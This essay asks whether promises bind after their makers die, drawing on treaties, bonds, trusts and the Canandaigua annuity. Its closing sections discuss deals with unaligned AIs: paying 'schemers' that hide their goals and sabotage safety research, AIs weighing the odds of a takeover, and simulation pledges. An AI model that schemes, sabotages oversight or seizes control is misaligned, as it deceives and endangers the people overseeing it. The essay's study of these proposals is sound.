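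The count of people who kept the pledge may be too low. Collins and colleagues divided what each person gave, in life and by bequest, by the sum of that giving and the person's final net worth. This works for gifts made during life, because that money is no longer part of final net worth. But bequests are counted twice in the sum unless the researchers first subtracted them from final net worth. For example, someone who gives nothing while alive, dies with $10 billion and leaves $5 billion of it to charity has kept the pledge exactly. If her final net worth is recorded as the full $10 billion, the formula gives 5 ÷ (10 + 5), or 33%, and she counts as having failed.

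Undisclosed gifts would also make the true figures higher, and some estates were still unresolved. On the other hand, the researchers counted money left to foundations controlled by the donor's family, and much of that money may not reach a working charity for years. The report's totals are also inconsistent. It covers 22 people but lists only eight who met the pledge and 13 who did not. It values all 22 fortunes at $43.4 billion, but 14 of them at $59 billion. It is reasonable to conclude that a good many signatories died without giving half, but the exact proportion is unreliable.

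The signatories are mostly to blame for this, since they could have left half their money to charity in their wills. An executor has to follow the will, and so cannot give away more just because the dead person once promised to. The children could give more afterwards out of what they inherit. If people who inherit a parent's money should also keep the parent's promises, the children seem to owe something, because they hold wealth that the parent publicly promised to give away. But Marian had promised her goddaughter in particular. The pledge names no charity, so no charity can tell the children that the money should have gone to it.

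## Promises made by generations that have died

Chapter 9 of the book of Joshua describes a promise that outlived everyone who made it. The Israelites were conquering Canaan, and God had ordered them to make no treaties with its inhabitants. Envoys from the nearby town of Gibeon arrived in worn-out sandals, carrying mouldy bread, and claimed to be from a distant country. Joshua agreed to let their people live, and the leaders of Israel swore to it. Three days later the Israelites learned that the Gibeonites were their neighbours. The leaders kept their word, though they made the Gibeonites cut wood and carry water for them.

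Some four hundred years later, by the Bible's count, King Saul tried to wipe out the Gibeonites. According to 2 Samuel 21, a three-year famine followed in the reign of David, Saul's successor, and God told David that Saul's killings had caused it. David asked the Gibeonites how he could make amends. They demanded seven of Saul's male descendants, and he handed over two sons and five grandsons, whom they killed.

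By David's time, everyone who had sworn Israel's oath to Gibeon or heard it sworn was dead. Most modern readers will think it monstrous that Saul's grandsons died for what he did, but it is much easier to accept that the people of Israel still had to keep the oath.

### Treaties that end with a reign

Early modern jurists faced the same problem whenever a king died. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius considered how far a peace made by a king binds his state and successors in *On the Public Faith, by Which War is Concluded*, a chapter of his work on war and peace. He and later writers distinguished personal treaties from real ones. Emer de Vattel explained the distinction in detail in *The Law of Nations* in the eighteenth century.

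A personal treaty ends when the ruler who made it dies or stops reigning. A real treaty attaches to the state and lasts as long as the state does, unless the parties set a limit. Vattel tells them apart by looking for evidence of what the parties intended. The king's name in the text doesn't prove that a treaty is personal, since it may be there only to show who was reigning.

| Feature of the treaty | Kind | Reason |
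|---|---|---|
| A republic made it | Real | The state itself is the party, and its officials only acted for it |
| It is perpetual, or runs for a fixed number of years | Real | Its length does not depend on anybody's life |
| The king made it for himself and his successors, or for the good of the kingdom | Real | He meant it to outlast him |
| It gives the state a permanent advantage | Usually real | It is personal only if the other side clearly meant a favour to that king |
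| It protects the king and his family | Personal | It has no purpose once they are gone |

When the evidence doesn't settle whether a treaty binds later rulers ("real") or ends with the ruler who made it ("personal"), Vattel presumes that it is real if it benefits both sides and personal if it burdens mainly one. He reasons that a ruler is unlikely to have meant to burden his kingdom heavily for ever, and that an ally who wanted this should have got it in writing. If the presumption is wrong, he thinks it fairer for the ally to miss a gain than for the kingdom to suffer a loss.

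A personal treaty ends when one of the kings who made it dies, but his successor may still have obligations arising from it. If one king has delivered his half of an exchange and the other then dies, the dead king's successor must deliver the other half or return what the state received. But if two kings promise to defend each other for life, and one dies after receiving help and before giving any, his successor owes only gratitude. Each king had accepted the risk of giving more help than he received.

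By these tests the oath to Gibeon was real, since Israel had no king at the time and the leaders swore on behalf of the whole people, with no end date. But the story is weaker evidence for inherited promises than it looks, because Saul would have wronged the Gibeonites even if Joshua had promised them nothing. Vattel points out that a treaty not to harm someone creates no new right, since everyone already has a right not to be harmed. A better test is a promise of something the other side could not otherwise claim, such as money.

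### The state as promisor

Vattel says a republic's treaties survive changes in its members because "it is the state herself that contracts", and the people who negotiated were only its instruments. A state can literally make a contract because it has ways of making decisions, recording them and paying for them that do not depend on particular people. A minister signs a treaty as the holder of an office, and whoever holds that office a century later can look up what the state undertook and do it.

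When a government has to carry out a promise it made long ago, the promisor has not changed, so the difficulty about Marian's heirs, who had promised nothing themselves, does not arise. The other side can form expectations about what the government will do, rely on them in making plans, and perhaps even trust it.

A lasting body can also be the promisee. Yvonne can no longer release Zaina or complain of a breach, but a nation that received a promise two centuries ago can still do both. If both parties are lasting bodies, both still exist even though everyone who took part in making the promise has died.

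It can be hard to say when a body has stopped being the same one. Vattel thought that a republic's treaties survive even if it becomes a monarchy, except for treaties about the form of government. For example, an alliance between two republics to preserve popular rule ends once one of them submits to a king. Conquests and partitions are harder to judge, and a future civilization that inherited only our territory would be harder still.

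The more serious objection is that states pay for their promises with other people's money. A taxpayer born long after a treaty was signed may take little comfort in knowing that the same state made the promise.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

That complaint is close to Jefferson's in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter he wrote in September 1789 while American minister in Paris. He asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and thought he could prove that it does not.

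Jefferson began from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use a thing and take what it produces, but not to use it up. When a man dies, Jefferson argued, his land goes back to society, and his child or creditor gets it only because society's laws give it to them. He therefore has no natural right to commit the land or its next occupant to paying his debts. If he did, he might spend several generations' income from the land during his own life, and it would then belong to the dead.

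Jefferson extended this to whole nations because, he argued, a group can have no more rights than its members have between them. The law can make an heir pay a dead man's debts out of the estate, but he thought there was no law above two successive generations, which stood to each other like two independent nations. The historian Herbert Sloan's *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (1993) describes much of the letter as commonplace for its time. But Jefferson also tried to calculate when a generation's promises run out.

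Thomas Jefferson started with an imaginary generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. Because real generations overlap, he argued that a debt lapses once most of the people who were adults when the nation contracted it have died.

To calculate how long one generation could bind the next, Jefferson used the French naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people had died. If that many people were born every year and lived to the ages in the table, a society would always contain 348,417 people over 21. Half of those alive at any moment would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. He concluded that no nation could validly extend a debt beyond that term, and that every constitution and law expires at the end of it.

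The number of years Jefferson calculated depends on death rates, and in a country where most people reach eighty, his method would give more than thirty. A deeper problem is that his imaginary society stays the same size, so by the time half the original adults have died, half the living adults have come of age since the debt began and had no say in it. Jefferson therefore let a promise bind many people who never made it, as long as they were not yet a majority.

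Jefferson's examples are more persuasive than his arithmetic. In one, Louis XV's generation borrows from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry". It pays no interest for 19 years, after which France owes 12⅝ per cent a year for ever. By then the money is gone and most of the borrowers are dead. Few people would think that the borrowers' grandchildren had to pay. But these grandchildren also got nothing from the loan, whereas many public debts do benefit later generations.

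### Madison's replies

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written in February 1790, Madison answered that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state. The dead have improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements should carry out the terms that came with them. Some debts mainly benefit later generations. A country that borrows to repel a conquest spares its descendants the consequences of defeat, and 19 years may be too short to repay the money. Madison thought the debt of the newly independent United States was perhaps of this kind. His condition was that the living should not owe more than the dead had advanced to them.

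This resembles the argument that Leo should pay his mother's debts out of what she left him. But Leo could have turned down his inheritance, and citizens can't turn down being born in a country that won its war. In that respect they are more like Ruth, who did not owe the loan that paid her school fees. Madison's argument is more convincing if the debtor is the state. The United States agreed to borrow, received the money and still has the independence it paid for. Its citizens then owe taxes toward the debt because they are members of the state, as they do for its other expenses, whether or not each of them personally accepted a benefit.

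Madison's other reply was that people can assent to laws tacitly, by not objecting to them. He feared that if all laws lapsed every 19 years, most property rights would lapse too, and people would fight over whether to revive them. He also thought that a majority can bind a minority only because everyone has, in theory, consented to majority rule. Without tacit consent, each person who came of age would have to accept majority rule expressly. This is a problem for Jefferson because his calculation relies on majorities.

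However, silence is poor evidence of consent when dissent is difficult. David Hume compared people who stay in their native country to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, whose only way to leave is to jump into the sea. Jefferson likewise wrote that the power to repeal a law does not show that people accept it, because unequal representation, factions and bribery obstruct repeal.

Tacit assent is even less help with promises to outsiders. Citizens who dislike a law can campaign to repeal it, but they cannot cancel a foreign debt by voting against it, so their silence is weak evidence that they accept it. Madison seems to have seen this, since he defended public debts by pointing to their benefits and appealed to tacit assent only for constitutions and laws.

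### Expecting successors to keep promises

Neither reply explains why a state should keep an old promise that no longer does its citizens any good. The Australian philosopher Janna Thompson offers a reason that does not depend on what they gained. In *Inherited Obligations and Generational Continuity* (1999), she observes that some promises, such as marriage vows, end when the person who made them dies, but that people make others with no such limit in mind and tend to think their successors should keep them.

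1. The present generation makes treaties, loans and other commitments that it expects its successors to honour.
2. Anyone who makes a moral demand of others must be prepared to meet similar demands.
3. Earlier generations made similar commitments and expected the present generation to honour them.
4. The present generation should therefore honour them, as long as the demands are reasonable.

In The Conversation's *It's Remembrance Day, so what do we owe the dead?*, Thompson applies the same reasoning to reputations, burials and bequests. Her argument does not depend on the dead having interests now. People will not care after they die whether anyone meets their requests, but they care when they make them, and that is when they have to be consistent. Partridge had argued that respecting the wishes of the dead is in the interest of the living. Thompson makes the stronger claim that the living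 are sometimes morally obliged to respect those wishes.

G. Peter Jemison, a member of the Seneca nation, makes a similar appeal to consistency in ICT's *Treaty of Canandaigua Remains a Powerful Symbol of Native Sovereignty*. He replies to critics who say treaties with Native Americans are invalid because they are so old that, by the same reasoning, the United States Constitution is invalid too. Few people would accept that conclusion, though Jefferson could have, since he thought constitutions should expire.

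Suppose a generation makes no demands on the next. Its members borrow only what they can repay in their own lifetimes, and every treaty they sign ends when they die. The first step of Thompson's argument is then false of them. She could answer that no actual generation behaves like this, and that a government selling thirty-year bonds has no standing to repudiate its predecessors' bonds.

Thompson's argument shows why most generations would be hypocrites if they ignored old promises, but it does not deal with the imaginary case. It would be strange if the generation in that case could cancel what its country owed to foreigners just by deciding to make no long-term promises of its own. The foreigners lent their money to the country and had no part in any understanding between its generations. A debtor who could escape in this way would in effect be releasing himself, which was Hobbes's objection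 to promises made to oneself. The foreigners' claim to repayment seems to rest on the simpler fact that the country borrowed their money and still exists.

An earlier generation might have made a promise it had no right to make, such as a treaty with a neighbouring state to always send back anyone who escaped from slavery there. Thompson's argument would not bind the present generation to that treaty, even though this generation wants its own treaties kept. Thompson requires good moral reasons behind any demand on successors, and no generation could reasonably ask the next to help enslave people. Vattel likewise held that "no one can be validly engaged to support injustice".

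Thompson also denies that people can require their successors to carry on a tradition. She thinks today's members of the Australian Labor Party should honour Gough Whitlam, its former leader, but do not have to share his vision of Australia. By the same reasoning, a generation could pledge its country's money to a foreign church, but not its grandchildren's membership.

Israel's leaders arguably had no right to swear their oath to the Gibeonites, since God had forbidden such treaties and the Gibeonites had lied to get it. But keeping the oath only meant sparing people's lives. Successors sometimes ought to keep a promise that should never have been made, particularly if the other side has relied on it for centuries.

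Successors have a motive to decide that an inconvenient promise was never valid. Vattel made this easier by holding that a treaty ruinous to a state is void. The legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi, quoted in an introduction to Vattel's chapter on treaties, warns that a state that judges for itself whether a treaty is ruinous may be bound only when it wants to be. One way to test a state's sincerity is to ask whether it would give back what it received in return for the promise.

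### Interest from Utrecht

Yale University owns a bond that a Dutch water board called Lekdijk Bovendams issued on 15 May 1648. The board borrowed 1,000 guilders from Niclaes de Meijer, a canon in Utrecht, to pay workers on a set of piers that protected a bend in the river Lek. It promised to pay de Meijer, or whoever held the bond after him, 50 guilders a year in perpetuity.

Yale bought the bond in 2003 and collected 26 years of unpaid interest. In 2015 a curator, Timothy Young, went back and collected €136.20 for another twelve years, according to *A living artifact from the Dutch Golden Age*. His account in Design Observer gives the interest as €11.35 a year. The Dutch still honour such bonds. DutchNews' *World’s oldest bond celebrates 400 years with a €300 payout* (2024) reports that the New York Stock Exchange had just sent two people to Utrecht to collect on an even older one.

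In *Infinity has a price*, the finance professors Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst attribute the bond's survival largely to the water board's power to tax. The board could pay even in 1810, when the Netherlands defaulted on its national debt. Its successor, Stichtse Rijnlanden, still has an income and, because it maintains the same dike and piers, a reason to exist. The bond's form also helps, because the successor pays whoever presents the document and records each payment on it or on an attached sheet. Nobody has to trace de Meijer's heirs or argue about what is due.

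Madison would probably have approved of this debt, since the people who now live behind the dike still benefit from it. But the promise has also become very cheap to honor. During the seventeenth century the interest rate fell from the 5% that de Meijer had accepted to 3.5% and then to 2.5%, and inflation has since made even that trivial, so the Dutch have had little reason to stop paying.

### Cloth from Washington

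The United States also has an annual payment, which dates from a treaty its envoy signed with the Haudenosaunee, or Six Nations, at Canandaigua, New York, on 11 November 1794. The United States got peace and free passage through Haudenosaunee land. In return it recognised the nations' right to their lands, gave them $10,000 in goods, and promised more goods every year. The text in the New York State Museum's *Treaty of Canandaigua* (2025) sets the yearly amount at $4,500, "expended yearly forever" on clothing, animals, tools and the pay of craftsmen. By Vattel's tests this is plainly a real treaty, because a republic made it and its terms are perpetual.

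The government still spends the $4,500 each year, now on cloth, according to the historic site Ganondagan. Nobody provided for inflation in 1794. Members of the Cayuga Nation once received enough calico to make their own clothes, but ICT reported in 2011 that each person's share was down to about a foot of muslin. The Seneca Nation is offering its members one yard each from April 2025, according to a notice it published. The Mohawks get none because the government now believes no Mohawk leaders were at the signing, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

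The cloth keeps coming partly because sending it is routine, and officials can do it without being moved by what George Washington's government promised. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Fund Distribution Process* lists the treaty and an Act of 1799 as authority for the spending and names the official responsible. ICT describes another official ordering the muslin by telephone.

Haudenosaunee leaders have also insisted on cloth instead of money, because each delivery is evidence that the treaty is still in force. Both sides commemorate the signing every November, and Onondaga Nation's *Canandaigua Treaty* (2026) describes the treaty as reaffirming the Nation's sovereignty. Vattel noticed that new kings usually renewed their predecessors' treaties even when already bound by them. He thought people take an obligation more seriously when they have given their own word.

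The United States has been much less faithful to the treaty's protection of Seneca land. In the 1960s it built the Kinzua Dam in Pennsylvania, which flooded about 10,000 acres of Seneca land and displaced some 600 people. The government paid more than $15 million in compensation, but the Seneca had pleaded with it not to take the land. Benjamin Falter, a local museum educator quoted in WXXI News' *Treaty of Canandaigua, now 232, still shapes U.S.-Haudenosaunee relations* (2026), calls the flooding a direct violation of the treaty.

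Everyone who signed at Canandaigua had been dead for more than a century by then, but it was always clear who had broken the promise and who could complain. The Seneca Nation is still pressing its land claims. In 2023 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss its lawsuit over a New York State highway that crosses Seneca territory. On billboards beside the road, drivers can read that the state owes the nation more than $675 million.

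## How a pledge can be made to outlast its makers

The landowner who promised a neighbour that a path would stay open could have granted a legal right of way, which later owners would normally have had to respect whatever they thought of the promise. Most promises cannot be attached to land. People who want such a promise kept after they die can put money in trust, name someone who is entitled to complain if it is broken, write the promise into an institution's rules, or ask each generation to renew it.

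### Putting money in trust

A trust keeps pledged money from going to the heirs. Signatories of the Giving Pledge, for example, could have moved half their fortunes to trustees while they were alive, and their children could not have kept that money. But the giver loses the money at once, and the living can't easily move it to a better use later.

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, tried to make a trust last for 200 years. He left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend at 5% interest to young married tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship there. In instructions quoted in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, 1993), he predicted that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for another hundred years. He expected each fund to hold £4,061,000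 at the end, with £1,061,000 for the city and £3 million for the state.

Franklin's arithmetic was sound. At 5% a year, £1,000 grows to about £131,500 in a century (1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰). He rounded this to 131 times the original sum and applied the same multiple to the £31,000 invested for the second century, which gives £4,061,000. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) puts the forecast for the two funds together at $36 million, which implies about $4.43 to the pound.

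| | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin's gift | £1,000 (about $4,444) | £1,000 (about $4,444) |
| Forecast after 100 years | £131,000 (about $582,000) | £131,000 (about $582,000) |
| Value at the first division | $424,946 in 1893 | $172,350 in 1907 |
| Amount kept for the second period | $102,456 | $39,274 |
| Value in 1990 | About $4.5 million | About $2 million |
| Annual growth before the division | 4.6% | 3.2% |
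| Annual growth after it | 4.0% | Nearly 5% |

The Boston figures for 1893 come from the court and from *City of Boston v. Curley*, an earlier case about the fund. The Philadelphia figures come from Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*. Boston's value in 1990 is the $6.5 million total that Butterfield (1990) reported in *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble*, minus Philadelphia's $2 million.

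Each city spent about three quarters of its fund at the first division, so growth before and after it must be calculated separately. Comparing Boston's original £1,000 directly with its fund in 1990 gives only 3.5% a year because it ignores that spending. The $102,456 that Boston kept in 1893 grew about 44-fold in 97 years, or 4% a year. At the 5% Franklin expected, it would have reached about $11.6 million.

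Philadelphia's fund fell behind Boston's in the first period and partly caught up in the second. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, Boston gave up on Franklin's loans and invested in the stock market. Carosa (2017), in *The Tale of Two Trusts*, blames politicians, who in his account interfered with Philadelphia's fund in the late nineteenth century and with Boston's after the Second World War. He reports that Boston's fund was worth five times Philadelphia's in the early 1950s but only twice as much at the end.

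The timing fits the growth rates, but Boston's fund may instead have grown slowly in its second century because of how it was invested. When the parties to the 1993 case listed its assets, three quarters were loans and most of the rest was in Treasury bills, which are safe but seldom grow fast. A single list doesn't establish how the managers invested over several decades, so the cause remains uncertain.

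The money outlasted its first purpose. Boston made its last loan to a married apprentice in about 1886, partly because far fewer young people were serving apprenticeships. Yenawine concludes that the managers in both cities failed to keep lending to individuals for the full 200 years, as Franklin had wanted.

Franklin had also relied on an office that disappeared. He chose as Boston's managers the selectmen, who governed the town, and the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches. After Boston became a city, its aldermen claimed to have succeeded the selectmen. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* describes how the court rejected that claim in 1903 and appointed nine new managers the following year. Franklin's heirs had meanwhile sued and lost. The first payment was due in 1891, but the technical school that Boston built with it did not open until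 1908.

A trust can avoid some of this trouble, but not all of it, if its terms specify how to replace trustees. Lawsuits are a drawback of making a promise last. The 1993 judgment lists eight earlier occasions on which the court had considered Franklin's gift.

### Naming someone who can complain

In 1959 the managers of Boston's fund asked the court to end the trust more than thirty years early and let them spend the money on the technical school. The state legislature, the city council and the mayor had all approved the plan, so the people best placed to protect Franklin's instructions wanted to set them aside.

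The court refused, saying that even if the loans had become useless, Franklin had also wanted to give money to the city and the state at the end of 200 years. In 1977 legislators proposed promising the money to Boston University instead, and the court advised that this would be unconstitutional. The school tried again after the 200 years were up, and in 1993 the court ordered that the money go to the city and the state, as Franklin had asked.

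Franklin was fortunate that the court resisted. Someone making a promise today could name an outsider whose job is to object. Yvonne, for example, could have let her sister enforce Zaina's promises or release Zaina from them, although the sister might have been stricter than Yvonne.

A trust usually already has someone who can enforce it, either a beneficiary or, if the trust is charitable, the attorney general. But suppose Marian had left £10,000 for the care of her dog. The dog can't sue, and caring for one dog is not a charitable purpose. This would be a purpose trust, which is set up to achieve something rather than to benefit particular people.

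Under the model trust code that many American states have adopted, Marian could name a person to enforce the trust, and a court could appoint one if she didn't. A trust for an animal can last as long as the animal lives. For most other non-charitable purposes, the code's standard limit is 21 years, though some states allow longer. English law recognises only a few non-charitable purpose trusts, mainly for pets and graves, and generally limits them to 21 years too, though ordinary trusts can last much longer. Jersey sets no limit, but it requires an enforcer who is not also the trustee.

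An enforcer has to be paid or has to care about the trust, because the job brings no share of the money. Over a long period the enforcer may die, lose interest or become friendly with the trustees. The trust therefore needs a way to choose the next enforcer, preferably without leaving the choice to the trustees.

### Writing the promise into an institution's rules

An institution can keep a promise without a separate fund if its rules require officials to keep it, as with the cloth that the United States sends the Haudenosaunee. But the institution gives up some freedom. If a college accepts a farm from a donor and writes into its statutes that it will always teach one of her descendants free, it must find the money even in a bad year, when it might prefer to help a poorer student.

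People who can change the rules can also drop the promise. The college could require a three-quarters vote to change that statute, but a large majority may be easy to find when the promise becomes expensive. Requiring the family's consent would protect the descendants better, but it would also let the family block a sensible change or demand payment for agreeing to one.

Rules also fail when the institution closes, unless another body takes over its duties, as the Dutch water board's successor did. And officials can follow the wording of a rule while inflation erodes the promise, as it did with the cloth. A pledge of money meant to last should include a rule for adjusting the amount as prices change.

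### Asking each generation to renew it

People who renew an old promise give their own word, so they can no longer raise Jefferson's objection that the dead have bound them. A regular ceremony like the one at Canandaigua also reminds people what they owe.

Ceremonies require few resources, but each one gives the living a chance to refuse to renew the promise. If one generation refuses, the next may never hear of it. People may also keep attending the ceremony while breaking the promise, as the United States did when it flooded Seneca land.

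Renewal is therefore safer when something else keeps the promise going between ceremonies. Philadelphia had Franklin's money in 1990 because a trust had held it for two centuries, but he had left the city free to decide how to spend its share. The city first planned to spend its $520,000 on promoting tourism. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, people objected, and a panel recommended educating young people in trades and applied sciences, which was closer to Franklin's interests. His instructions did not require this, but some people in Philadelphia still wanted to honour his purpose.

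### Promises to AI systems

AI companies and researchers have begun to consider promises to AI systems, including unaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with what humans want. An unaligned AI might cooperate if it expected a reward. But it might have to wait for that reward until its developers could check whether it had really cooperated, and by then the people who made the promise might be dead.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and without them nobody can run it. The promise also covers models that Anthropic uses significantly inside the company from then on, and it lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

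The promise could therefore outlast everyone who works at Anthropic now, but the company could close. The words "at minimum" allow for a longer arrangement, yet the commitment names nobody who would look after the weights if Anthropic failed, or who could complain if the company deleted them. Anthropic made the announcement to the public, so it is unclear whether the promise was made to the models.

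Anthropic also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record their preferences, but it did not promise to act on them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. As an exception, the company kept it available. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that there is no similar commitment for future models. These promises are modest, but Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* in 2025 that he had seen no other AI lab go as far.

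Keeping an AI's weights makes it possible to reward the AI later, since nobody can reward one that no longer exists in any form, but someone must still provide the reward.

#### A fund that an AI cannot own

A person promised a reward can ask for the money now or sue for it later. An AI can't own a fund or take anyone to court, because the law does not treat it as a person. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025) proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. "Schemers" are AIs that hide their unaligned goals.

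A developer might offer such an AI a reward for admitting that it is unaligned, or for no longer sabotaging safety research. The developer would donate money to the foundation and earmark it for that AI. The foundation would invest most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. To make that check possible, the foundation would also have to make sure that the AI's weights and the records of its behaviour survived. The trustees would then spend the money as the AI wished, as long as this was legal and did not endanger humanity.

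The AI would have to trust the foundation instead of the developer, which is an improvement because the developer might profit from keeping the money and the trustees would not. But Redwood Research admits that the legal system isn't designed for such an arrangement and that binding the trustees might be hard. It recommends choosing trustees who care about the mission and looking for a jurisdiction where someone could sue them for betraying that mission.

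Choosing good trustees works for one generation, but after that the foundation would need an enforcer. A purpose trust could provide one, but a 21-year limit might end the trust before anyone could judge whether the AI had cooperated. A place like Jersey looks more suitable, if its courts accepted the AI's goals as a valid purpose. A charitable trust would avoid the time limit, but giving one AI whatever it wants may not benefit the public. An AI waiting for its reward might also reasonably fear that a court would redirect the money under cy-près.

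#### What the fund should hold

*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (Finnveden, 2025) also suggests moving promised resources to a foundation that has to fulfil the promises. In one scenario it considers, an AI company pledges 10% of its shares to pay AIs. The shares could be worth a great deal, but they would be worth nothing if the company went bankrupt, so a foundation meant to outlive the company would have to receive them early and sell many of them. One reader of the notes objected that companies can't come close to guaranteeing long-term promises to AIs, because it isn't clear that any particular company will still have the power to keep them.

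The fund also has to be large enough to make waiting worthwhile. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that developers should train AIs to prefer a likely small payment to an unlikely huge one. In its main example, an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world if it rebels and a 51% chance of getting paid if it cooperates. The AI is so risk-averse that a payment worth about $394 today is enough to make it cooperate.

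If this AI values future payments 10% less for each year of delay, the offer has to rise to about $633 for payment in five years and about $5.4 million for payment in a century. But $394 invested at the 4% that Boston earned would grow to only about $20,000 in a century, so the promise would become much harder to fund as the delay grew. Paying late would cost far less if the AI cared nearly as much about the distant future as the present. Redwood Research accepts that delayed payment doesn't suit an AI that strongly prefers to have its resources now.

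#### Who would still want to pay

*Risk-Averse AIs* lists several ways to make offers to AIs more credible. Individuals could make personal promises, companies could adopt honesty policies or create teams to pay AIs, and someone could set up a charitable trust to fulfil AIs' reasonable requests. The most ambitious option is to give AIs the legal right to own property and make contracts.

These options also differ in how long they are likely to last. A person who makes a promise can die, and a company's team can't outlast the company, but a trust can survive both. An AI with property rights could hold its own reward and defend it in court, so it would no longer need a human enforcer. But a later government could take those rights away. The paper also warns that AIs may not expect payment if society changes radically in the meantime.

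Davidson (2023) is more hopeful in *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, a draft written to provoke disagreement. He proposes paying AIs after a "singularity", by which he means a time when people have solved AI alignment and become extremely rich, so paying would cost them very little. He thinks this could happen within a few decades, when many of the people who made the promises would still be alive to keep them.

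That last reason disappears if every promisor has died. Davidson adds in a footnote that after such large changes even living promisors might be unwilling to honour their promises, or unable to because some group of humans had taken over. He suggests setting aside a pot of money to honour them. Reluctant successors would then have to take money that already belonged to the fund, which is harder to excuse than failing to hand over their own. The pot would do much less to stop a group that had taken over and controlled the courts.

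## Whether pledges to reward AIs would bind after every pledger has died

Davidson's pot of money is for AIs in our own world that help. A promise to reward such an AI is a direct pledge, because the reward goes to the same AI that could have harmed humanity and did not. In a simulation pledge, people promise that a successful future civilization will simulate AI takeovers and reward the simulated AIs that spare the humans. Matolcsi (2024) proposed such a scheme in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, posted on the forum LessWrong, and offered to help pay for it.

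### Ten planets for sparing the Earth

Matolcsi proposes a five-step scheme to give an unaligned AI that has taken over the world a selfish reason to leave people alive.

1. Humanity, or a civilization much like it, builds a superintelligent AI that shares its goals, and goes on to settle a large part of the universe.
2. The civilization spends a small fraction of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are so good that a newly built AI inside one can't tell that it isn't in the real world.
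3. In some simulations an unaligned AI takes over, and the civilization watches what it does next.
4. The AI passes the test if it stops anyone building another dangerous AI, does the humans no other harm, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
5. If the AI passes, the civilization reveals itself and gives the AI ten real planets. If the AI fails, the civilization stops it, and the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

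Matolcsi admits that he made up the number ten. He would give the AI fewer planets the more people it killed while taking over, but would still give two to an AI that left some humans alive and free.

Suppose an unaligned AI takes over the real Earth and wants to make as many paperclips as possible, the stock example of a goal that nobody intended. It can't rule out being in one of these simulations. Sparing the humans would lose it one planet's worth of paperclips if Earth is real, but gain it ten planets' worth if Earth is simulated. Matolcsi thinks it would find the gamble worthwhile. Despite his title, he doesn't regard this as a trick, because people in worlds where things went well would really be giving up resources to save people in worlds where they went badly. Decision theorists call such an exchange, between parties who can't contact or affect each other, acausal trade.

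Matolcsi wrote that if he lived to see such a future, he would put a lot of his own resources into the simulations and the rewards, and he encouraged others to do the same. He thought a small number of people could supply enough. If everyone now alive received an equal share of the reachable universe, about eighty of them would together own a hundred-millionth of it, which he thought was roughly enough. He was therefore relying on pledgers who were still alive to keep their own pledges, and if they have all died, someone else has to provide the resources.

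### Promising on behalf of a later self

Even a pledger who lived long enough might not keep the pledge. Matolcsi explained that he now fears AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a few planets seems a very small sacrifice to prevent it. A million years later, with his friends safe, he might see the pledge only as a waste of ten good planets. He described his commitment as "just my current self yelling at my future self" to keep it anyway.

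Wei Dai, another member of the forum, asked why the later self would keep the pledge. A child might vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, Dai argued, but would ignore the vow as a rich adult. Matolcsi replied that an adult who had solemnly promised to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures would probably do it. Dai answered that rich people hardly miss small sums because they have already bought most of what they want, but a person who values the billionth planet as much as the first would miss every planet that went to an AI.

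This exchange is mainly about motives. Hobbes's objection to promises made to oneself also applies, since Matolcsi could later release himself from his promise. But he made it in public and asked readers to join him. If some did, each might owe it to the others to keep the promise, and the last one alive would be in Zaina's position.

Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, advised against promising to carry out the scheme, because acausal trade might have dangers that nobody yet understands. He thought people should promise only to consider the argument carefully when the time came. Matolcsi then made a weaker promise. If humanity succeeds and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know. Unless a reason against the scheme has emerged that nobody knows of today, he will argue for it and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his resources on it.

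That exception is sensible, but after Matolcsi's death, the people who stood to keep the planets would judge whether it applied.

### A better use for the planets

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that a successful civilization would want to give up part of its own universe to save part of another. In a comment that Matolcsi quotes, Soares guesses that "one big universe is more than twice as Fun as two small universes". By "Fun" he means roughly whatever makes a future good. If he is right, the civilization would lose more than it rescued.

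Matolcsi answers that many people would obviously give up a few planets to save an Earth, and that they could give these up from their own share without asking those who disagree. He would not call a future good if nobody in it wanted to make that trade or nobody was free to make it. He also accuses Soares of inconsistency. Since Soares warns people that AI will probably kill their children, Matolcsi thinks Soares should either favour using a billionth of the future's resources to prevent those deaths or admit that the children are not his main concern.

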